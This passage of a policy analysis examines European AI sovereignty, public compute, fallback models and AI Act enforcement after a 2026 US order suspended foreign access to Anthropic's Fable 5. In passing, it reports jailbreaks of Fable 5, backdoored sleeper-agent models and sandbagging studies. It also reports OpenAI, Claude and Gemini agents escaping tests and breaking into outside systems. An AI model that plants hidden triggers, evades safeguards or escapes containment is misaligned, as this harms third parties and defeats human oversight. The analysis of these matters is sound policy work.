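Governments can also give compute to safety researchers in universities and non-profits. AISI's first Challenge Fund offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. A project that spent a full £200,000 grant on renting chips at $2 an hour would get about 135,000 chip-hours. That is not quite enough to repeat the poisoning study, and it would leave nothing for salaries. Access to a public machine could therefore be worth as much to such a project as the grant.

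AISI recognised this in its larger Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Amazon offered the researchers up to £5 million in cloud credits, which were useful but were for private rather than public compute.

The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States is a clearer example. With $9 million from the National Science Foundation, a team led from Northeastern University runs large open models on a public supercomputer in Illinois. Researchers elsewhere can submit experiments that read or change a model's internal activity without having the dozens of chips needed to run it. Many users share one running copy, which keeps the cost per user low. The project has released open software and provides remote access to models such as the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The methods researchers develop this way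 could help evaluators detect hidden abilities.

Neither this project nor the poisoning study required a developer to change anything. The poisoning result gives developers a reason to check their data more carefully, but it is hard to trace any particular safeguard to it. There is much clearer evidence that AISI's direct tests of OpenAI's products changed what OpenAI did.

### People before machines

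Critics of spending on compute argue that the bottlenecks are access and talent, not compute. In the AI Office's first months, CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* quoted the American strategist John Boyd's order of priorities: "People, ideas, machines". Within three months of its founding, AISI had hired people with more than 50 years' combined experience at frontier developers, whereas the AI Office still had no head of its safety unit after a similar period.

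The evidence since then mostly supports the critics. Britain's testers are more influential than Europe's, even though Europe has the larger computer. More chips would not have given the EU access to Mythos any sooner, and 40 people cannot make use of thousands of chips while also reading developers' safety reports and answering complaints. Martino Lena mentions a proposal from Hungary to put EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, where they would need almost no European compute.

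Defenders of public compute can reply that it helps attract good researchers, who want to run ambitious experiments. A government that can't match OpenAI's salaries can at least offer them chips. Some of the most informative methods, like the retraining that exposed hidden abilities in the sandbagging study, also require control over the weights. An evaluator that works only on a developer's servers may reveal its test questions. It can also lose access overnight, as many foreign users of Anthropic's models did in June, which can't happen with an open model running on its own machines.

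This reply justifies reserving a share of an existing machine, but hardly justifies building a new one. Two per cent of JUPITER would give the AI Office about 480 H100-equivalents, enough to run ten copies of a large open model all year. Renting the same capacity for a year at $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent would cost $8.4 million, more than twice the yearly value of the AI Office's evaluation contracts. EuroHPC could probably provide that share long before the AI Office had hired enough people to use it.

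## A domestic model as a fallback

Good testing can show a government that a foreign model is unsafe, but excluding the model would still hurt the people who use it. If doctors, programmers and civil servants have no alternative ready, the developer can guess that officials will back down, however strong the evidence. A government may therefore want a model it can run on domestic machines, even if that model is never the best in the world.

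In June 2026, Europe lost access to a leading model without warning, although the decision was the American government's.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of organisations for cyber-defence. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

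The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company then tested could produce the same exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic still trained a new automated filter, called a classifier, which blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

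The company promised the American government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, and computing power for official research. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Washington had withheld a market and obtained extra safety practices within three weeks. This is a clear case of leverage, even though some of the promises extended earlier cooperation and the new filter may not have made anyone much safer, since weaker models could do the same damage. The government could withhold the market partly because Americans had good substitutes. Opus 4.8 was only about two weeks old, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still on sale.

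### What Europe lost

European customers had the same substitutes, which limited the damage. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, too short a time for many companies to come to depend on it. heise's *Europe can and must break free from AI dependencies* judged the loss to cybersecurity teams minor, because few had yet organised the data such a model needs to give useful results.

The shock was more about what could happen next time. Birchall (2026) reported in *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers worldwide and that its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken the possibility of a cut-off seriously and that there was no ready alternative.

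The European Commission first said it was studying the consequences for European users. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, added that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The next day the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, called for cooperation and described Europe as an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*).

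Anthropic could not lift the order, so the Commission then took the matter to the White House. Britain asked for an exemption and did no better. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that American officials told Downing Street there was "zero chance" of getting one.

On 15 June, France's official advisers on AI published *Dependence Day?* (French AI and Digital Council, 2026), which described the order as the arrival of the "kill switch" that Europeans had feared. The council thought a long or large-scale cut-off of ordinary services such as office software was unlikely, but believed the United States now treated language models as strategic assets. It wrote that hosting data centres in France might help in negotiations but could not stop Washington from switching off an American service. It wanted European governments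 to reserve part of their public compute, including JUPITER, for building frontier models.

The French AI and Digital Council wanted a fallback for the sake of independence. In its note, the Council is sceptical about AI safety and attributes warnings of catastrophic risk to large technology companies' strategy of keeping the best models for themselves. A government that shared this view might build an excellent domestic model and never use it to back up a safety demand.

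The Decoder reported that other European experts were divided over whether Europe should invest jointly in its own AI or use contracts and trade policy to secure access to American models. According to Respublica, Siemens, Renault and Orange were already combining American, Chinese and European models to avoid relying on one supplier.

### What public machines have trained

Publicly funded researchers have been training language models for years. In 2022 an international group of more than a thousand researchers trained BLOOM, with 176 billion weights, on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. A European team later used 400 chips on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer to train EuroLLM-9B, a much smaller model that covers all the EU's official languages.

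The most thoroughly documented example is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team trained the larger version on up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips in Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. The training data contained 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English.

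A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, and JUPITER could repeat the run in about eight days.

Apertus is unusually open. Companies such as Meta let people download a model's weights but keep the training data and methods largely private. The Swiss team also published its code, intermediate versions of the model and the means to rebuild the training data. The team was equally careful about the law. If a website's owner had asked automated collectors to stay away, it removed that site's pages from the data, even those collected before the owner objected. It also filtered out personal information. During training, it left a small fraction of tokens out of the error calculation, which makes it harder for the model to memorise and reproduce long passages.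 The team published the documentation that the AI Act requires, although Switzerland is not in the EU.

In the team's own tests, the 70-billion-weight Apertus model averaged 67.5% on a set of general language tasks, compared with 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1-70B. The Meta model was then 14 months old and had not been at the frontier when it came out. Apertus was much weaker at mathematics and programming, partly because it lacked the long trial-and-error training that produces good reasoning models. A ministry could use it to translate or summarise documents, but a programmer who had lost access to Fable 5 would find it a poor replacement.

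OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025, has similar aims. About 20 universities, companies and computing centres plan to use EuroHPC's machines to build open models for all the EU's official languages and several others. The three-year budget is €37.4 million, of which the EU pays about €20 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole budget would rent roughly 20 million chip-hours, less than a third of what a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. Free time on public machines therefore helps the project a great deal, but the budget also has to cover researchers' salaries, and it could not pay many of them what frontier developers offer.

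### The European Future AI Initiative

The newest project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), is much larger. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. It will be a non-profit. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the expected start of work in the second quarter of 2027.

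The governments' main contribution may be chips. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated news summary, gives a figure of 100 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If these are H100-class chips, a year's allocation could cover one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and leave 30% for experiments, which is a serious amount for a public laboratory. The funding is more limited, with private commitments averaging €160 million a year, or little more than a day of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget.

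The founders seem to know that they cannot win by copying OpenAI on a smaller budget. They want EFAI to study new kinds of AI, such as models that represent the physical world. This is a sensible research choice, but it makes EFAI a less dependable fallback, because a new approach may fail or take many years to match the models people already use.

### Mistral

Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, is a private Paris company founded in 2023. It thanked the operators of the public supercomputer Leonardo when it released its first model, but it has since relied mainly on investors and commercial compute. ASML invested €1.3 billion in the company in 2025. By June 2026 Mistral was in talks to raise another $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Mistral now runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres.

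Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion weights, nearly ten times as many as Apertus, and anyone can download it. It debuted sixth among open models on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In July, McNeil (2026) wrote in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that Mistral had not kept pace with OpenAI or with Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek.

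Even so, Mistral is probably a better fallback than any public model. It has paying customers and staff to support them, and it can improve its models continually instead of waiting for the next grant. But no government controls Mistral, so it could move, sell itself to a foreign buyer or refuse safety conditions placed on it. European officials might also be more lenient with the only serious domestic alternative, which would make their demands on American companies look like protectionism.

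### Open-weight models on domestic chips

A government can download an open-weight model as its fallback instead of training one, and run it on domestic machines. The best of these models come from China, but neither the developer nor the developer's government can switch off a downloaded copy. Barczentewicz tried the Chinese model GLM 5.2 in June and guessed in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* (2026) that it was five to six months behind Fable 5. He could do most of his coding with it, although it needed more guidance and checking.

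The gap has since narrowed, at least on general tests. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December. The gap in hacking skills is wider. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October.

The number of chips this fallback needs for inference depends on who uses it. Suppose one copy of a large model runs on 48 chips and answers 1,000 people at once. A government with a million staff who use AI, 5% of them active at any moment, would need 50 copies, or 2,400 chips, which is a tenth of the number in JUPITER. At the same rate, a hundred million users across the economy would need 240,000 chips. That is more than the public share of all seven gigafactories at their minimum size, and agents that work for hours would need far more. Public compute could keep ministries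 and hospitals running through a cut-off, but most companies would depend on commercial data centres.

A government can check much about a downloaded model without the developer's permission, as AISI does. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of several DeepSeek models. Under a common jailbreak, the most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The centre is part of a government competing with China, but anyone can download the same weights and check the result.

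A model's training data is much harder to check. Chinese developers seldom publish theirs, and reading the weights does not reveal what was in it. Someone could have planted a hidden trigger, as AISI and its partners did in their data-poisoning study. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. An evaluator who did not know the trigger could run thousands of tests and see nothing wrong.

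Running the model on an isolated network prevents it from sending data to anyone, and a second model can inspect its code for flaws. These precautions only partly solve the problem, and they do nothing about the model's weak safeguards. If Europe excluded an American model for helping people make weapons, the fallback would have to pass the test that the American model failed. Otherwise, everyone might switch to an open model that gives such help more readily, and the exclusion would have made matters worse.

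### How the cost grows with the lag

The example below uses invented figures to show why the lag matters. Suppose one foreign model gives a jurisdiction's users €12 billion a year in benefits beyond what they pay for it. Routine work, such as summarising and translating, accounts for €9 billion, and demanding work, such as advanced programming and cyber-defence, for €3 billion. An older model is nearly as good for routine work, so assume that its value there halves for every 48 months of lag. For demanding work, assume that it halves every six months. With L as the lag in months, the yearly loss in billions of euros is:

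loss = 9 × (1 − 2^(−L/48)) + 3 × (1 − 2^(−L/6))

Moving everyone to the fallback costs another €0.5 billion, once.

| Fallback | Loss on routine work | Loss on demanding work | First-year cost with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months behind | €0.4 billion | €0.9 billion | €1.8 billion |
| 12 months behind | €1.4 billion | €2.3 billion | €4.2 billion |
| 24 months behind | €2.6 billion | €2.8 billion | €5.9 billion |
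| None | €9 billion | €3 billion | €12 billion |

If officials expect the unsafe model to do €3 billion of harm in a year, they would be willing to exclude it with the three-month fallback but not with the others. The break-even point is a lag of about seven months. The developer can do this calculation too, so it will take the threat seriously when the fallback is close and probably ignore it when the fallback is a year behind.

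Even the two-year-old model halves the cost of exclusion compared with having no fallback. A fallback also makes a short exclusion affordable, since users of the 12-month fallback would lose only about €0.2 billion over 19 days, less than the cost of switching. Companies that have already built their systems to work with several models would avoid most of the switching cost, and that preparation costs much less than training a model.

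Barczentewicz warns against treating a lag of a few months as harmless. In cybersecurity, defenders must protect a large system while an attacker needs only one hole, and the same is true of some military and financial uses. The defender's loss from using an older model then depends on which model the attacker has, so it could be much larger than the table suggests. For example, a hospital may be in serious trouble if criminals use the latest model and its defenders have one from six months ago.

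The example also assumes a single foreign model, but excluding one American developer would leave the others, whose models are usually only weeks or months behind the best. In a dispute with one company, its competitors are therefore the best fallback, and Europe does not have to fund them. A domestic model matters when all the American models might become unavailable together, for instance because Washington retaliates for the exclusion. This is plausible. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that while Fable 5 was unavailable, the American government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

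Barczentewicz would deal with that risk by making the United States depend on Europe too. If European data centres served many American customers, cutting Europe off would directly hurt those customers. He thinks faster permits and grid connections could attract enough of this business without subsidies. The idea depends on a lasting shortage of compute in the United States, because otherwise the customers could move their work home.

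### A CERN for AI

CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries founded in 1954 because none could afford its machines alone. Politicians have borrowed the name for quite different plans. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called the gigafactory partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", according to EUbusiness, but the gigafactories are commercial data centres with no research staff. RAISE, another EU project, does support research. However, CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* describes it as a distributed network with €107 million, meant mainly to help scientists use AI.

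The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes something closer to the original: a single institution that would build trustworthy AI, with excellent researchers, its own large computers and the freedom to choose its projects. The think tank put the cost at roughly €30–35 billion over the first three years, many times EFAI's budget. It has argued that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP suggests that this is too pessimistic about the final training run, though perhaps not about the earlier experiments.

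After the June order, the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky urged the EU to join forces with middle powers such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, according to The Executive Brief's *U.S. cut off Anthropic's Mythos access Friday*. Such a coalition could combine European computers with British testers and Canadian researchers. The gigafactories are expected to cost €5 billion per 100,000 H100-equivalents, so the coalition would have to spend about €60 billion to match the 1.2 million that Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The members could afford that, since it is roughly 0.3% of the EU's yearly output, but it is six times the €10 billion that the EU and national governments together expect to put into all seven gigafactories.

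Adding members to a coalition brings in more money but makes disagreement more likely. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* argues that acting through the EU could reduce Europe's leverage in a stand-off over model access, because Eastern European countries rely on American troops to deter Russia and might give in to pressure from Washington. Britain, Canada and Australia also have close military ties with the United States, so a wider coalition would have the same weakness. A shared laboratory could survive such disagreements if each member kept a copy of the weights and could run the model without the others' consent. It would be much harder to guarantee that the members would agree to exclude an American developer.

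### Would another laboratory make the race worse?

Frontier developers already feel pressure to release models before their rivals do, and a well-funded public laboratory might add to it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In this model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when cutting corners matters more to winning than skill does. The danger also grows when teams know more about each other's progress.

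Supporters of a public laboratory can reply that a follower hardly changes the leaders' behaviour. OpenAI worries about Anthropic and Google, and is unlikely to skip a safety test because EFAI might catch up in three years. A non-profit without shareholders would also find it easier to delay a release, and could show that a carefully tested product can still be useful. If its model then helped a government enforce safety rules against the leaders, the race might become safer overall.

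The reply is strongest for a laboratory that aims only to provide a fallback, and it weakens as the laboratory approaches the frontier. EFAI's funders would expect results for their €30 billion, and politicians who had promised to catch up with America might not welcome a delay. Publishing could be a bigger problem than competing, because American and Chinese developers could use any better method that EFAI released. The founding governments could reduce this risk by requiring EFAI to assess its discoveries before publishing them, a rule that would be easiest to agree on before the laboratory opens in 2027.

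## What EU rules have obtained from frontier developers

Europe could shut out an unsafe product more easily if it had a fallback model, but its power to do so comes from law. The AI Act applies regardless of where a developer's offices and chips are, so OpenAI would still have to comply to sell ChatGPT in Germany even if it left every European data centre.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, gave this kind of influence its name. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she explains how EU rules spread to other countries without a treaty. A company changes its product to keep selling in Europe, finds one version cheaper to make than two, and sells the European version everywhere. Apple, for instance, switched the iPhone to USB-C worldwide after an EU law required it. But when another EU law made Apple allow rival app stores, it at first did so only for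 customers in the EU. Using software to check a customer's location costs far less than making two kinds of phone.

Bradford gives five conditions for the effect:

1. The market is large enough that companies want to stay in it.
2. The regulator has the legal powers and expertise to enforce its rules.
3. Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a company that follows them satisfies other countries too.
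4. The rules cover something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. (Bradford calls these inelastic targets. Capital, by contrast, can leave.)
5. The company cannot cheaply make a separate version for the regulated market, a condition she calls non-divisibility.

When all five conditions hold, companies choose to follow EU rules abroad, which is the *de facto* effect. In the *de jure* effect, other governments copy the rules into their own laws.

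Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied this theory to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They tentatively concluded that both effects were likely for parts of the law. They thought the *de facto* effect most likely at large American technology companies with "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They also considered how early in development a company would have to split off its European version. The company has to build two products if the split comes early, for example because the rules govern training data, but may only have to add a notice to the screen if it comes late.

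Their main prediction remains untested because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The rules for frontier models, which were not in the Commission's original 2021 proposal, took effect first.

### The five conditions at the frontier

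Frontier developers want access to the European market. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earns about 29% of its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Anthropic's sales there have been growing fast.

The fourth condition also holds. A developer can move a training run from Finland to Texas, but customers such as German hospitals and French banks will still be in the EU. This is the main advantage of market regulation over hosting data centres.

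The second and third conditions hold only in part. The Commission has strong legal powers, though the office that uses them is small. The Act is stricter than California's law in its compute threshold, its fines and its rules on access to models. But it lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, so its strictness applies more to procedure than to outcomes.

Whether a developer can limit compliance to Europe depends on the duty. A developer trains one model for the whole world and would be unlikely to pay to train a second for Europe. If it tests that model for help with biological weapons, the results are valid in every country, and any improvements to the model's safety training apply everywhere too. Securing the weights also protects everyone, since a thief could use them anywhere. But a developer can send reports only to European officials, and it can delay a release only in Europe.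 The rules will therefore probably do more to spread testing and security beyond Europe than to spread caution about releases.

Other governments have since passed laws like the Act, but it is hard to tell how much they copied from it. The laws in California and New York rely heavily on published safety frameworks, which frontier developers invented before the EU required them.

### From a compute threshold to a set of duties

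The EU AI Act sets two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. Every provider must keep technical documents, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, have further duties.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it that does. This flexibility matters more as better algorithms reduce the compute a frontier model needs, although a model just under California's threshold would still have used almost ten times as much compute as the EU's threshold.

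Article 55 then requires the provider to:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply, but the extra time matters little at the frontier because developers replace their models quickly.

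### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't specify how many tests are enough or how fast an incident report must arrive. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of this detail. Signing it is voluntary, but gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with systemic-risk models, as the Commission notes in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

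A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework explaining how it will judge and limit four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Before it puts a new model on the market, it sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It also normally brings in outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified. After a serious incident, it has two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm.

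*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed nothing. xAI was free to pick the least demanding part of the Code, and it picked safety and objected to copyright, which suggests that the safety duties required little it was unwilling to do.

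Meta must still obey the Act, but as a non-signatory it has to show its compliance in some other way. The Commission has said that non-signatories can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

The Code also lets signatories write their own criteria for when a model's risks are "acceptable", though they must justify those criteria and may go ahead with a model only if it meets them. Martino Lena cites the example of OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI disclosed that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its alignment as the main safeguard. Reasonable people could defend that decision. The Code made it easier to examine but did not dictate what OpenAI should decide.

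### Powers since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had four main powers, which it exercises through the Office.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
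| 101 | Fine the provider |

Christoph describes the first three as an escalating sequence. The Commission can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient, or if its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts warns of a systemic risk. Before it demands changes, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

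*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has unusually broad rules on access. Officials can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. They can have as much access as the company's own employees, and can make the company switch off logs that would reveal what they were testing. Switching off these logs would stop evaluators from exposing their test questions when they work on a developer's servers.

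The same regulation allows emergency measures before a formal case begins. The Commission can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and the company appears to have broken the Act. In an ordinary case, it has to give the company its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond before imposing a fine.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum for refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers as for breaking the underlying rules. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

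### The first requests and the prepared cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. Those with systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose model providers, had found the office very cooperative until then. He inferred from the requests that it now expected companies to have classified their models, prepared their documents and appointed a European representative.

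By then the office had a more urgent problem, because OpenAI's agents had escaped a test in July and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. On 18 September, Google said a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials it took to be part of the exercise (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

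OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the office had found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told the Scientific Panel about the first requests five days earlier. They covered security, including whether companies test models in environments the models cannot break out of. They also covered outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The panel's experts told Virkkunen that leading laboratories had inadequate security and that many incidents might be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

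On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published two days later, reported no further news of the investigations. The Commission's spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Officials had asked, among other things, whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

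Four months after the powers took effect, the Commission had fined nobody and restricted no model. That is not especially slow. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first case, against X, within months but took two years to impose a fine, of €120 million. The first clear result of its new powers is that two frontier developers answered questions about containment that their voluntary documents had not. They could have been fined up to 3% of turnover for refusing, so this counts as leverage, though on a modest scale.

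### Does the Act cover a model still under test?

The cases may depend on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. According to Euronews, the break-ins happened at that stage.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, reads the exemption literally. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". In his view, lawmakers never imagined that an agent would escape a laboratory, and it is a stretch to say that a company has put into service an agent that escaped by accident.

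The Commission reads the Act more narrowly. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The incident affected some of Hugging Face's European customers. The Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison makes sense as policy, but it doesn't show which words of the Act apply. The exemption excludes "testing in real-world conditions", but *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, which normally need official approval. An accidental break-in doesn't fit that description well.

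Article 55 may give the Commission a better argument. The text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use. The Code also calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including before release. Bloomberg's sources seem to have this in mind when they say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then argue that OpenAI assessed its risks badly, using the break-in as evidence.

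Scannell could answer that Article 55 applies to providers of models the Act covers, and that Article 2(8) determines which models those are. This argument would be weaker for a company that later sells the model in Europe than for one that scraps it after the test.

A related dispute concerns models that a company has finished testing and uses only in-house. According to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the evaluation company Apollo Research, the Act arguably covers this use unless the company built and uses the system purely for scientific research. Research and testing before any use arguably fall outside the Act. That supports Scannell on tests, even though Pistillo reads the rest of the Act broadly.

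The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also suggests that the Act covers internal use. It cites a passage in the Act's preamble under which a provider that builds a model into its own system has generally placed that model on the market. The passage exempts models used for purely internal processes, unless they have systemic risk. A preamble helps judges interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself. The Act also refers to a company's own use "in the Union", which may exclude much of OpenAI's work because it is done in San Francisco.

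Californian law is clearer here, because SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Whether the law covers internal use matters in practice. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, and developers increasingly use their best models to build the next ones.

If Scannell is right, the Commission's powers mostly begin when a model is released. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a developer could refuse such a demand and challenge it in court. Even if the Commission won, the model might be obsolete by then. The literal reading seems stronger for the tests themselves, while the risk-assessment argument has a reasonable chance against a developer that later sold the model in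 Europe.

### What the developers did already

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish one. The Code came more than a year later and borrowed many of the companies' ideas, such as setting levels of dangerous capability in advance and deciding what safeguards each level needs. EU rules therefore did not bring about the frameworks, except perhaps at companies that were late to write one.

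The contents of the frameworks are better evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it would handle the problem through other policies. Google DeepMind's framework had no capability level for manipulation. The Code, published that July, made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that signatories must address, and in September Google DeepMind added a capability level for it. The timing suggests that the Code influenced this change but doesn't prove it, because the company attributed the addition to its own research and other researchers had worried about manipulation for years.

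| Practice | Before the Code | Under the Code | Did the EU cause a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Published voluntarily by the leading developers | Required, with a full copy for the AI Office | Hardly, for the leaders |
| Tests for manipulation | Varied by company | Required | Probably in part |
| Outside evaluation | Voluntary, on the company's terms | Normally required | Unclear |
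| Report to a regulator on each new model | None required | Required before sale | Yes |
| Incident reports to a regulator | None required | Required within 2 to 15 days | Yes, if companies comply |
| Delay of an unsafe release | Company's decision | Company applies its own criteria | No public case |

The effect of EU rules on outside evaluation is the hardest to judge, because AISI and private evaluators were testing frontier models long before August 2025. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before its release, then promised a few days later to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Martino Lena treats both as corporate decisions that outsiders could not have predicted from the rules. Alarm over that summer's escapes also gave Anthropic reasons for the promise that were unrelated to EU rules.

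As in California, the reporting duties are the clearest change. But the reports are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how candid developers are in them. The Scientific Panel's concern about unreported incidents also suggests that the duty to report them works imperfectly.

Like California's law, the EU's rules may also keep developers from dropping safety practices they already have, because a company that signs the Code and then abandons outside evaluation or incident reporting risks a fine. Comparing frameworks from before and after the rules would not reveal this effect, because the preserved practices would appear in both.

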